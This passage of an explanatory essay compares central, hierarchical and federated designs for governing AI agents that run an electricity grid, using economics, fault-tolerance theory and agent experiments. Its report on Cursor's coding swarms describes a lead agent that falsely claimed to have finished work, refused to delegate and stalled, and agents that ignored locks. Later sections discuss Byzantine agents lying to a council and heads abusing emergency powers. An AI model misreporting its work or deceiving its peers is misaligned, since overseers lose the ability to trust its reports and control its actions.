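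- Global: every agent acts on complete information about the chain, which in practice a central controller would collect and process.

- Local: each agent knows only how far its own element has moved.

- Hierarchy: each agent also receives averages from the managers above it. In a chain of nine, the third agent learns its own position, the average of the first three, and the average of all nine.

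- Multihierarchy: each agent receives similar averages, but for groups centred on itself.

Global control kept the chain straight with the weakest corrections, because it countered only movements that would otherwise have grown. Local control needed the strongest corrections, because agents also countered movements that would have died down by themselves. The hierarchy came in between, with only modest communication, and the multihierarchy did slightly better than the hierarchy.

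The researchers then added random errors to the corrections in a chain of eight agents. Local control was the most sensitive to these errors because it used larger forces, which made the errors larger too. The result was a surprise because their general analysis had predicted that global control would become unstable most easily if the agents influenced each other equally strongly in every arrangement.

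The hierarchy had the most difficulty with disturbances that crossed the boundary between two major groups, such as one between agents 7 and 13 in a chain of 27. There, the multihierarchy drew more help from agents further from the centre of the disturbance than the hierarchy did. The electricity tree may have the same difficulty, because two neighbouring substations in different districts may have no common superior below the top agent. Garicano and Prat describe a partial remedy by the economist Jacques Crémer, which is to group units so that transfers between groups are as predictable as possible.

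Delay could make control impossible. In one chain of eight, no force could keep the chain stable if the agents acted on positions more than 0.147 time units old. Hogg and Huberman gave all the agents the same delay in this calculation, so they did not test whether a centre would control less well because it gets information later than local agents do. They expect the extra delay of higher layers to matter little, because averages over a large area change slowly. That is plausible for a beam, but a blackout can spread across a whole region in seconds. Their agents also had no aims of their own and couldn't lie, so we can learn little about a federation from the simulations.

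### Local events and events that touch everybody

When a local event occurs, such as an overloaded line in the coastal district, the bloc head in a federated design has its district's total after 20 steps and can act without asking anyone. Its order reaches the workers two steps later. A hierarchy is just as fast if the top agent has left such decisions to the managers, but slower if they must ask permission. The centralised design is slowest if its apex reads one report per step, since the district's 100 reports alone would take 100 steps. With 100 parallel readers, it could total them in 8 steps and be the fastest, though its decision may suit the district less well if the reports omit something the local agents know.

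Garicano and Prat describe management by exception, in which agents work independently until one of them notices something abnormal. If a single alarm came on a quiet day, the apex would read it in one step in the centralised design, while in the hierarchy it would pass through three readers. The centralised design loses this advantage when hundreds of alarms arrive together, because most of them have to wait.

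For an event that affects everybody, such as a region-wide shortage, the centralised design is the fastest if its apex has enough readers. With 100 readers, the apex knows the total after 17 steps, and its orders reach all 1,000 workers one step later. The hierarchy takes 33 steps. The federation would take 31 without a vote, but the vote will usually make it the slowest. If the apex has to read alone, the centralised design takes 1,001 steps and will almost certainly be the slowest instead.

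Some events that affect everyone can be detected locally, so they don't need to be reported to the top. When a power grid runs short of power, its frequency falls throughout the region, and automatic switches can disconnect customers without waiting for orders. The top only has to decide in advance which customers lose power first, so a council that votes slowly doesn't delay the response if it has already made that decision.

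## Which decisions the top takes and which it leaves to others

The electricity region needs a single decision on which district loses power first, but the timing of each wind farm's repairs can be decided separately. If the top made both kinds of decision, it would have far more to read and would gain little. How much it should decide depends first of all on how strongly the parts of the society affect one another.

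### Modules that can run themselves

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups with strong ties within them and weak ties between them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

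Simon concludes that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their overall state. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building in the long run. The mathematical version uses a square table of the rates at which heat flows between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles in the same room listed together. The large rates fill square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small number ε.

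If the region worked like this building, each district could correct its own imbalances, and the top would only have to watch ten district totals and adjust the slow exchange between districts. Some of the region's business does work this way. For example, a late repair at one wind farm mostly affects its own district.

Agents that decide separately also need a way to tell whether their own decisions are right. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief has to try about 50 billion billion combinations on average to open it. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500 tries. Ten thieves could then take one dial each and work without talking. Without the clicks, dividing up the dials wouldn't help, because none of the thieves could tell whether their own dial was set correctly.

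Simon admits that very few conceivable systems meet the condition of near-decomposability, although he finds it common in nature and in organisations. The economy meets it only in part, because most industries deal heavily with a few others but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. In the electricity region, the grid's frequency similarly links every installation to every other within seconds.

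Links can also change strength. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linear causes, where a small change can have a large effect, are a problem for Simon's view. A power line that carries slightly too much can shut down automatically and overload its neighbours, so a link between two districts that hardly mattered one day may matter more than any other the next. The top may therefore need authority over links even if it almost never has reason to use it.

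The groups need not be based on location either. Simon notes that telephone wires allow strong ties between distant people, and he would identify social groups by who interacts with whom. If the region's batteries mostly trade with each other, a group of batteries might have fewer outside ties than a group of neighbours.

### What one rule for everybody costs

Weak ties make local decisions possible, but local decisions only help if the blocs need different things. The economist Wallace Oates made this precise in his 1972 decentralisation theorem. Suppose a service benefits only the district that provides it, and a central government could not provide it more cheaply than a local one. Then local governments that each choose the best level for their own district do at least as well as a central government that sets one level for all.

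Suppose each of the region's 10 blocs must keep some battery power in reserve. Considering only their own interests, the blocs would ideally keep 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 20 megawatts. A bloc's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal. The best uniform rule is the average, 15.5 megawatts, and the average loss is then the variance of the ideals:

((11 − 15.5)² + (12 − 15.5)² + … + (20 − 15.5)²) / 10 = 8.25

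If the blocs choose for themselves, each picks its ideal and the loss is zero.

Now suppose that a bloc's reserve also helps the other nine in an emergency, and that each megawatt is worth *s* to them in total. Economists call such an effect on others a spillover. For a bloc with ideal *a*, the value of a reserve *r* to the whole region is

−(*r* − *a*)² + *sr*

This is highest at *r* = *a* + *s*/2. A bloc that ignores its neighbours still chooses *a*, which is too low by *s*/2, so under local choice the region loses *s*²/4 per bloc. The uniform rule can account for the spillover by raising every bloc's reserve by *s*/2, and its loss remains 8.25. Local choice is better when *s* = 4, because its loss is only 4, but the uniform rule is better when *s* = 6, because the loss from local choice rises to 9.

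A larger spillover always strengthens the case for the centre in this example, but *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) finds that this isn't true in general. If districts spend more on a service than the centre would, a larger spillover lets everyone benefit more from the extra spending, which can favour local choice.

### An apex that can treat each bloc differently

The theorem compares local choice with a centre that treats everyone alike. Besley and Coate (1999), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, object that real centres rarely spend uniformly. No government builds equal flood defences on the coast and inland. In the battery example, an apex that knew all ten ideals could set each bloc's reserve at its own ideal plus *s*/2, and would avoid the losses from both uniformity and the spillover. An AI apex might come closer to this than any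 ministry, although it would still face Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge.

Besley and Coate conclude that a well-informed and benevolent centre would be hard to improve on, so the case for local choice depends on how centres actually make decisions. In their model, two districts each elect a representative to a legislature, which pays for services in both districts from a shared tax. If the legislature is uncooperative, whichever representative holds power spends too much on their own district and too little on the other.

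In a cooperative legislature, the problem is instead that voters elect representatives who want more spending than they do, because the other district pays half the bill. Suppose there are no spillovers and the median voter in each district wants to spend 20% of income on public services. By Besley and Coate's formula, each district then elects someone who wants to spend 33%, and both districts end up paying that much. Local choice is therefore better when spillovers are small, even if the two districts are identical. When spillovers are large, the districts want much the same things, and the centre does better.

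A federal council faces both problems, since its members come from blocs that share the costs. It has most to gain from handling only subjects with large spillovers, such as the order of power cuts. A single apex has no representatives to bargain with, but if it can treat blocs differently, it can also favour some of them. In Besley and Coate's model, an uncooperative representative who could tax the districts at different rates would take the other district's entire income. They suspect this is why federations usually have uniform tax codes. Blocs that doubt the fairness of an apex might likewise accept the drawbacks of a uniform rule because it limits how badly the apex can treat them.

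Local choice can also help a society learn. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) discusses laboratory federalism, the idea that districts can try different policies and copy the ones that work. This is a weaker argument against a single apex, which could order ten blocs to try ten settings and compare the results more carefully than the blocs would. However, the apex could only have them test settings it had thought of.

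### Formal and real authority

The top can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A superior who knows much less than a subordinate will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because any other choice might be worse. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

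In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate investigate several projects that look alike at first. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to it, and the subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to the superior, where *α* is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. When the superior has formal authority, it chooses its own favourite if it is informed and otherwise approves the subordinate's proposal. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, it can expect

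*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

When the subordinate has formal authority, the superior's favourite wins only if the subordinate has learnt nothing, so the superior can expect

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

For any fixed *E* and *e*, the superior does at least as well by keeping formal authority. But keeping it can lower *e*, because a subordinate has less reason to investigate if its superior may overrule it.

Suppose the top agent and the coastal manager are choosing a plan to repair the grid after a storm. The region's best plan is worth 100 to the top agent, and the manager's favourite is worth 80. The manager values the region's best plan half as much as its own favourite. The top agent learns about the plans with probability *E*, and the manager with probability *e*. If the work of investigating rises with the square of *e* at a suitable rate, the manager chooses an *e* of 1 − *E* when the top agent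 can overrule it, and 1 − *E*/2 when the top agent can't.

| Chance that the top agent is informed | Value to the top agent if it has formal authority | Value to the top agent if the manager has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 74 |
| 50% | 70 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 83.2 | 80 |
| 90% | 90.8 | 84.5 |

A top agent that is informed half the time does worse than one that is never informed, because it discourages the manager without knowing enough to take the manager's place. With these numbers, the top agent should keep formal authority only if it is informed more than two-thirds of the time.

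Subordinates may also hide information. If their interests differ enough from the superior's, helping it learn more hurts them because it will then overrule them more often. A subordinate with formal authority, however, benefits from a better-informed superior because it can choose whether to follow the superior's advice.

Aghion and Tirole find that a superior should delegate decisions that matter little to it but a lot to the subordinate, especially where it can trust the subordinate's choice. Companies often leave purchasing and manufacturing to their divisions but keep control of advertising and long-term investment, which also affect other divisions. In an intermediate arrangement, the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can reverse the decision at some loss to itself, so it steps in only when a lot is at stake.

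How far this applies to AI agents depends on their goals. Agents that share the apex's goal don't lose interest when it overrules them and have no reason to hide anything from it. But the apex still can't control what it has no time to check. If 1,000 workers each send it a proposal and it can properly examine only 100, the workers have real authority over the other 900, even in a fully centralised design.

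Where goals differ, the model gives a reason to prefer a federation on subjects that the blocs know best. The top of a hierarchy can promise not to overrule its managers, but it can break that promise whenever it learns of a plan it likes better. A bloc with authority of its own doesn't depend on such a promise, so it has more reason than a manager to investigate.

### From equal agents to a tree of planners

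The makers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, have tried several ways of dividing decisions among AI agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes their first attempt, in which all the agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or ignored it. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three would have.

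The team then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent had read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the whole project. A society without a top can evidently neglect work that matters to everyone, even when all its members have the same goal.

The team's next design, described in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, had a planner write a plan, an executor hand out its tasks to workers, and a judge decide whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when workers discovered something new.

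The team therefore gave planning and execution to a single lead agent, which made this the closest of their arrangements to the centralised design. This agent had to plan, explore, hand out tasks, check on workers, review code and merge the results. It stopped working at random times, did the workers' jobs itself, refused to hand out more than a few tasks, and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Lin concludes that the agent had too many roles at once.

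The version that worked organised the agents as a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When a planner finds that its area can be split, it creates subplanners, which take full responsibility for the pieces and can create subplanners of their own. Each worker takes one task and completes it on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers. It then sends the planner that requested the task one report, including any concerns and unexpected findings. At their peak, the agents made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) an hour, during a week-long run that produced most of a web browser.

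The team also removed its central integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the work and merged it, because hundreds of workers had to wait in line for this agent. When every commit had to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole swarm while many agents rushed to fix it. The team therefore chose to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, and it suggests a clean-up pass before release.

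The designers found they could change whether Simon's condition held. The browser's code began as one large block, so agents had to wait while the computer rebuilt it. In a later run, the swarm split the code into many self-contained packages, and its throughput rose several times over. A society may likewise be able to leave its top with fewer decisions, for example by giving each district enough batteries to get through an ordinary evening on its own.

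Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the browser was buggy and incomplete, and that one of Cursor's engineers said he wouldn't replace Chrome with it.

### The SQLite rebuild

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes the team's later test of an improved swarm against the old one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to the original code or the internet, and nobody told them about the test suite that would grade the result. The team ran both swarms with the same AI models for the same amount of time. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%.

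The runs with the model Grok 4.5 differed most clearly in how often agents interfered with each other's work. One form of interference is a merge conflict, which occurs when two agents change the same code in ways that software can't combine automatically.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
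| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, but Lin attributes most of this activity to wasted work. So the browser swarm's 1,000 commits an hour are also poor evidence of progress.

The old swarm had 54 packages partly because planners that were unaware of each other built the same thing in different ways, which Lin calls split-brain design. Three of the packages handled SQL, the language of database queries. The new swarm's planners must make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches below them decide the same question. This rule fits both Simon and Oates, since a choice that several branches depend on has large spillovers. In the electricity region, it would mean that two districts never separately decide how to use the same power line.

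Planners could also disagree knowingly and keep undoing each other's changes. The new swarm's agents record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the relevant document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the result reaches the code through the links. A neutral agent also settles merge conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it sees only the disputed work, so the rest doesn't have to queue.

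Some decisions moved down to individual agents. Agents had been reluctant to change the program's core code even when it needed changing. The new rules let an agent change core code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to build, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt their parts. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's intermediate arrangement, because the agent acts without permission but others can still undo the change. The same rule would be much more dangerous in a power grid, where the failures would be blackouts.

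Only a few decisions seem to need the most capable agents, judging by the cost of the rebuild with different models. It cost $1,339 with the expensive Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, and $10,565 for similar quality with GPT-5.5 in both roles. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes the difference in the workers' costs almost entirely to model prices. But Lin reports no run with a cheap planner and expensive workers, so the experiment can't show that ability matters more at the top than at the bottom.

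### How much the coding swarms can show

All of these results come from a company describing its own product. The company itself chose the tasks and checked the runs for cheating. It changed many things at once between the old swarm and the new one, including the review of finished work and the software that stores the code, so the new division of decisions may not fully explain the fall in merge conflicts. The results may also depend on the wording of instructions. Lin left out the model GPT-5.6 Sol because it went into runaway spirals and the team had no time to adapt its prompts.

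The programmer kiankyars (2026) provides a little independent support, having built a version of SQLite with a much smaller swarm and found that parallel work is valuable only with strict boundaries between tasks. But this was the same kind of task, and software is unusually easy to divide, because each agent can work on its own copy and quickly test whether its part works. An agent that controls a substation has no separate copy of the grid to work on, so its mistakes affect the real one.

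The swarms also had one owner and one goal, so no agent had a reason to misreport. The experiments therefore tested the flat, centralised and hierarchical arrangements under favourable conditions, and they did not test a federation. Cursor's subplanners have full responsibility for their areas, but the planners above them delegate it, and the company could redesign the whole tree whenever it failed. If the subplanners had belonged to ten companies, those companies would have had to agree to the rule that no two branches decide the same question, and to every later change in who decides what.

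## How a federation's council reaches a binding decision

A federation's council has no superior to settle its disputes, so its members must settle them by exchanging messages. Some messages may arrive late, and some members may be broken or under an attacker's control. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different members different things. The ten bloc heads of the electricity region need a procedure that never leaves two honest heads obeying contradictory orders, even if a few heads are Byzantine.

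### One decision, step by step

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed such a procedure for copies of a computer service that must carry out the same requests in the same order. Suppose the region is short of 100 megawatts, and the northern head proposes that every district give up 10. Adapted to the council, the procedure has four steps:

1. Proposal: the northern head gives its order a number, say 41, signs it and sends it to the other nine heads.

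2. First exchange: each of the nine checks the signature, and checks that it hasn't already accepted a different order numbered 41. If it approves of the order, it tells all the other heads.

3. Second exchange: once a head sees that seven heads, including the proposer, back the same text, it sends everyone a message committing itself to order 41.

4. Commitment: once a head holds seven such messages, counting its own, it treats the order as binding and passes it to its supervisors.

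The second exchange is there in case the proposer fails. If the northern head stops responding, the next head in a fixed rotation takes over and might give the number 41 to a different order. But if at most three heads are Byzantine, at least four of the seven commitments came from honest heads. The new proposer must hear from seven of the ten heads before it starts. Four plus seven is more than ten, so at least one of those honest heads will tell it about the original order 41.

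In Radner's model, where reading a message takes one step, the vote adds 12 steps for most heads and 13 for the proposer. The last order would reach the workers after 44 steps, compared with 33 in the hierarchy, even if no head needed time to think.

Copies of a computer service check only whether a request is valid, while bloc heads also judge whether they want it. Byzantine heads therefore have some influence over which proposals pass. If three of them refuse everything, a proposal needs the approval of all seven honest heads. If the three support a proposal, it needs only four honest heads.

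The proposer also influences the decision. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents who vote on one leader's answer at a time may adopt a poor one, and that they need another round each time a leader is faulty. It suggests evaluating every member's answer at once. The electricity council could do this by having each of its ten heads submit a plan before they vote.

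### Why ten heads can withstand three liars

The limit on the number of liars comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes a hypothetical group of generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one he sent.

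Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will agree if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 faces the same problem and has to obey his own order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

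Nine generals can't withstand three traitors either. If they had a method that worked, three generals could each play the parts of three of the nine, and would then be able to withstand one traitor among themselves, which is impossible. In general, *n* members can withstand *f* Byzantine ones only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A council of ten heads can therefore withstand three liars, but one of nine can withstand only two. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies even if agreement only has to be approximate, as when the loyal generals must attack within ten minutes of one another.

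*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) reaches the same limit by counting. A council of *n* members can't safely wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, because the *f* Byzantine members may never reply. Any two groups of *n* − *f* members share at least *n* − 2*f* members. Up to *f* of these may be Byzantine, which leaves *n* − 3*f* honest ones. At least one shared member must be honest, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

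The electricity council has ten heads and must tolerate up to three that lie or stay silent, so its quorum (the number of commitments an order needs) is seven. Any two groups of seven share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 heads, and at least one of the four is honest. An honest head never commits to two different orders with the same number, so two contradictory orders with the same number can't both get seven commitments. With a quorum of six, two groups might share only two heads, and both could be liars. With a quorum of eight, three silent heads could block every decision.

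If a commander sends two conflicting orders with signatures that nobody can forge, the lieutenants can show them to each other and prove that he is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages let loyal generals agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. But their method requires generals to notice when a message is missing, which in practice means knowing how long messages can take. Castro and Liskov don't assume that members know this. Their members also sign messages, but they can't distinguish a silent colleague from one whose message is late, so they still need 3*f* + 1 members.

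An attacker who delays messages can therefore stop the council from deciding but can't make it contradict itself. Engineers use "safety" to mean that the council never makes contradictory decisions, and "liveness" to mean that it eventually decides. If a council rations electricity, losing liveness for long enough could be as harmful as a wrong decision.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The procedure ensures that honest heads reach the same decision, but that decision may still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty instrument produces meaningless readings, their method only guarantees that every processor uses the same meaningless reading. If all ten heads rely on one weather service and it misses a storm, they can all agree to keep too little power in reserve. Using several separate instruments would help, and taking the median of their readings stops a few absurd ones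 from distorting the result. Tolerating up to three faulty heads also gives little protection if the heads are likely to fail together, as copies of one model may.

Discussion can make a group more confident of something false. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small language models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view, then used the measurements from 73,080 exchanges to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the simulated population became confident that false claims were true, regardless of how the agents were connected.

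The cause was a small bias in each exchange. If every round raises average confidence by one percentage point, a population that starts 20% confident in a false claim is certain of it after 80 rounds. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may not share the bias. But the result is a reason for bloc heads to record their own estimates before they hear anyone else's.

### When the network splits

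Suppose a fault in the communication network separates six heads from the other four, while power lines still connect all ten districts. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 that such a split forces a choice, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later. According to The Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ*, their CAP theorem holds that no shared data store on an unreliable network can guarantee all of the following:

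- Consistency: all members act as if there were a single, up-to-date record.

- Availability: every request eventually gets an answer.

- Partition tolerance: the store keeps its other guarantees even when the network loses messages.

Suppose the six heads promise the region's shared battery to a hospital on their side. A factory on the other side then asks the four heads there, who haven't heard about the promise, whether the battery is free. If they answer from their old records, they may promise it a second time, so they have to wait if they want to be sure. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) makes the same point about computers, which may have to delay operations until the network recovers in order to behave like a single copy of the data.

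The council's seven-vote rule prioritises consistency. Neither the group of six nor the group of four can pass anything, so the council stops making decisions until the fault is repaired. If the split were seven to three, the seven could pass a decision only if all of them replied and agreed.

A simple majority would let the group of six carry on, but it would be unsafe if some heads were Byzantine. Suppose a fault separates eight honest heads into two groups of four, and two Byzantine heads can still talk to both groups. Those two could vote with each group, so that each has six votes for an order that contradicts the other's.

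According to Wikipedia's *CAP theorem*, Brewer later called the usual "2 out of 3" summary of his theorem somewhat misleading, because designers have to give up consistency or availability only while the network is split. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, by Gilbert and Lynch, adds that some systems guarantee consistency and provide as much availability as they can, while others do the reverse. The council could make this choice separately for each subject. During a split, each side could issue its own storm warnings, since two conflicting warnings do little harm, but neither side should reassign a shared battery.

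The blocs can also keep running their own districts, because their authority there doesn't come from the council. In the other two designs, the side that can still reach the top agent carries on as before. Agents on the other side have to wait for orders, follow standing instructions or guess, and if they guess, they may contradict the top agent.

### How many votes to require

Seven votes is the right quorum for guarding against three liars, but the blocs will also care about who can outvote them. Under a simple majority, six blocs could decide that the other four always lose power first. A unanimity rule would prevent this, but it would also let a single faulty head block everything and make old decisions hard to change.

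Suppose the council has set a uniform battery reserve of 15.5 megawatts for the ten blocs, whose ideal reserves are 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 20 megawatts. New wind farms then make supply less predictable, so every bloc wants 3 megawatts more. The ideals now run from 14 to 23, with an average of 18.5. Each bloc votes for a new reserve only if that reserve is at least as close to its ideal as the old one.

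| Votes needed | Reserves nobody could change before the wind farms | Highest reserve the council can adopt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 15 to 16 | 20.5 |
| 7 of 10 | 14 to 17 | 18.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 11 to 20 | 15.5 |

If a decision needs seven votes, the council can only just reach the new average. Under unanimity it can't change the old rule, because the blocs that want 14 and 15 megawatts prefer that rule to any increase. If a bloc's loss is again the square of its distance from its ideal, unanimity keeps the average loss at 17.25 instead of letting it fall to 8.25.

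The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this problem the joint-decision trap in 1988. His examples were joint programmes of Germany's federal and state governments and the European Community's farm policy. When a policy continues until all the governments agree to change it, any government that benefits from it can preserve it. That government can usually also block a change to the voting rule, so the trap is hard to escape.

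An expiry date would weaken the trap, since a veto would then end the policy instead of preserving it. But the expiry date would also give more power to any bloc that prefers no common policy. For the order of power cuts, no policy could be worse than an old one.

### Side payments and emergency powers

The blocs that want a change can also pay the others to accept it. Raising the reserve from 15.5 to 18.5 megawatts increases the total loss of the three blocs with the lowest ideals by 36 units and reduces that of the six with the highest ideals by 126. If blocs can pay each other in the same units, the six can compensate the three in full and still be 90 units better off in total.

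Under unanimity, however, each of the three can hold out for most of that 90. Other blocs may start to oppose proposals they like in the hope of a payment, and the council can't easily check how much a bloc would lose. Blocs that can't pay each other can trade votes on different subjects. This gets proposals through, but a later council that wants to change one part of the bargain may have to renegotiate all of it.

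Neither remedy is fast enough for a blackout. The council could agree in advance that one named head may give orders for an hour once the grid's frequency falls below a certain level, and that extending the hour requires seven votes. This would restore much of the speed of a single apex, but also some of its dangers, because an attacker would know which head to take over, and a vote the next day can't undo a power cut. The trigger should be something all the heads can measure, since a head that can declare an emergency itself has an incentive to do so to gain power. Time limits can also fail. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, but Sulla and Caesar both held the office without that limit.

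Lowering the quorum to six in emergencies could let the council issue contradictory orders when they would do the most harm, because the only members shared by two groups of six may be liars. In this respect, it would be worse than naming a single head.

### Experiments with language-model agents

The theorems show that a good procedure exists, but they don't show that AI agents left to talk among themselves will find one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent preferred a particular number, and none was a traitor. A group succeeded if, within 50 rounds, all its members settled on the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

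Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16, and most failed groups ran out of time. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Warning that traitors might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even when there were none. Adding just one real traitor to a group of eight made agreement much rarer, although these traitors could not send different messages to different agents, the ability that makes the generals' problem so hard.

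Ordinary software can repair much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. When they added two traitors, well within the theoretical limit, the honest agents agreed in one of ten trials at the standard setting. They then used a program to discard the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, and the honest agents agreed in all ten trials. The program still worked when it discarded more proposals than there were traitors, so its user needs only an upper limit on the number of traitors.

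The traitors' proposals were easy to filter out because they were extreme numbers, and cleverer traitors could have proposed numbers near the middle. The filter also works only on proposals that lie on a scale, so it can't be used to choose among ten repair plans. Even so, the experiment suggests that a council of AI agents should leave counting votes and checking quorums to a fixed program, and use the agents' judgement only to decide how to vote.

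Bloc heads also want different things, unlike the agents in these two experiments. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents in a network where each could see only its neighbours' choices. They had 50 rounds to all choose the same colour, red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if on the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree.

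Six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games (8%). People in similar experiments had succeeded in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the conditions. The newer ChatGPT 5.6-sol succeeded in 129 of 180 (72%). Its agents gave up their preferred colour more readily when most of their neighbours disagreed, and they passed on news about distant parts of the network.

The pattern of connections still affected how often the agents agreed. When the researchers arranged the ChatGPT agents in nine tight groups of four, with a single link from each group to the next, the agents never agreed in 30 games without messages. When they could send messages to their neighbours, they agreed in 18 of 30 games. In a network with more links between distant agents, they agreed in 23 of 30 games without messages and in all 30 with messages.

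A federation consists of tight groups, so its blocs may struggle to agree if they talk only to adjacent blocs. A council lets the head of each bloc talk directly to all the others. Private messages between heads may not help, since games with more private messages ended in agreement less often.

These results don't necessarily contradict Dhayalkar's finding that connections hardly matter, because the two studies measured different things. Dhayalkar looked at which belief a population ended up with when its agents had nothing to gain from any particular answer, while Jones and colleagues tested whether agents with competing interests would agree at all.

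Societies of agents can also adopt a common rule without voting on it. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with 1.6 million registered accounts, of which 174,458 had posted or commented. On Moltbook, 93.5% of posts got no reply. The researchers scored how equal the members of each discussion were in their overall activity, with 1 meaning complete equality. Moltbook scored 0.41, and face-to-face meetings at a human conference scored 0.69. A few very active agents dominated Moltbook's discussions, while most others only commented on those agents' posts.

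The researchers also ran discussions among agents based on 22 models, mostly in groups of 8 to 24. The agents debated for eight rounds whether they should always state how confident they were and number their points. Under identical conditions, the share that supported the rule at the end ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost all with GPT-5.4.

Lu and colleagues conclude that connections limit collective behaviour more than the agents' abilities do. Their evidence is mixed. The equality score was nearly the same for every model, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers had assigned the agents to their groups. Support for the rule, which the agents did control, depended heavily on the model.

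They also ran 1,040 simulations with simple programmed agents in place of language models. When 5% of agents followed a norm at the start, it spread to 91% of them if they met in pairs but to only 2% if they met in threes. When 15% followed it at the start, it spread to 97% of agents who met in threes. But an agent in a pair could adopt the norm after meeting one follower, while an agent in a group of three needed both of the others to be followers. The difference between pairs and threes may therefore come as much from this adoption rule as from group size.

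The observations of a real AI society cover only Moltbook, and the researchers flagged 66% of its active agents as probable puppet accounts. They say they can't tell whether the agents or the site's feed and ranking system produced the lopsided discussions, and that finding out would require a second platform with a different design.

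## How errors and failures spread through each design

Suppose the electricity region depends on the coastal manager's figures. The manager may misjudge how much reserve its district needs, it may stop responding, or an attacker may take control of it and send orders in its name. A precaution against one of these problems can make another worse. If more agents have to approve each decision, they catch more misjudgements and make an attack harder, but more agents also have to be running before a decision can be approved.

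### One reviewer, two or ten

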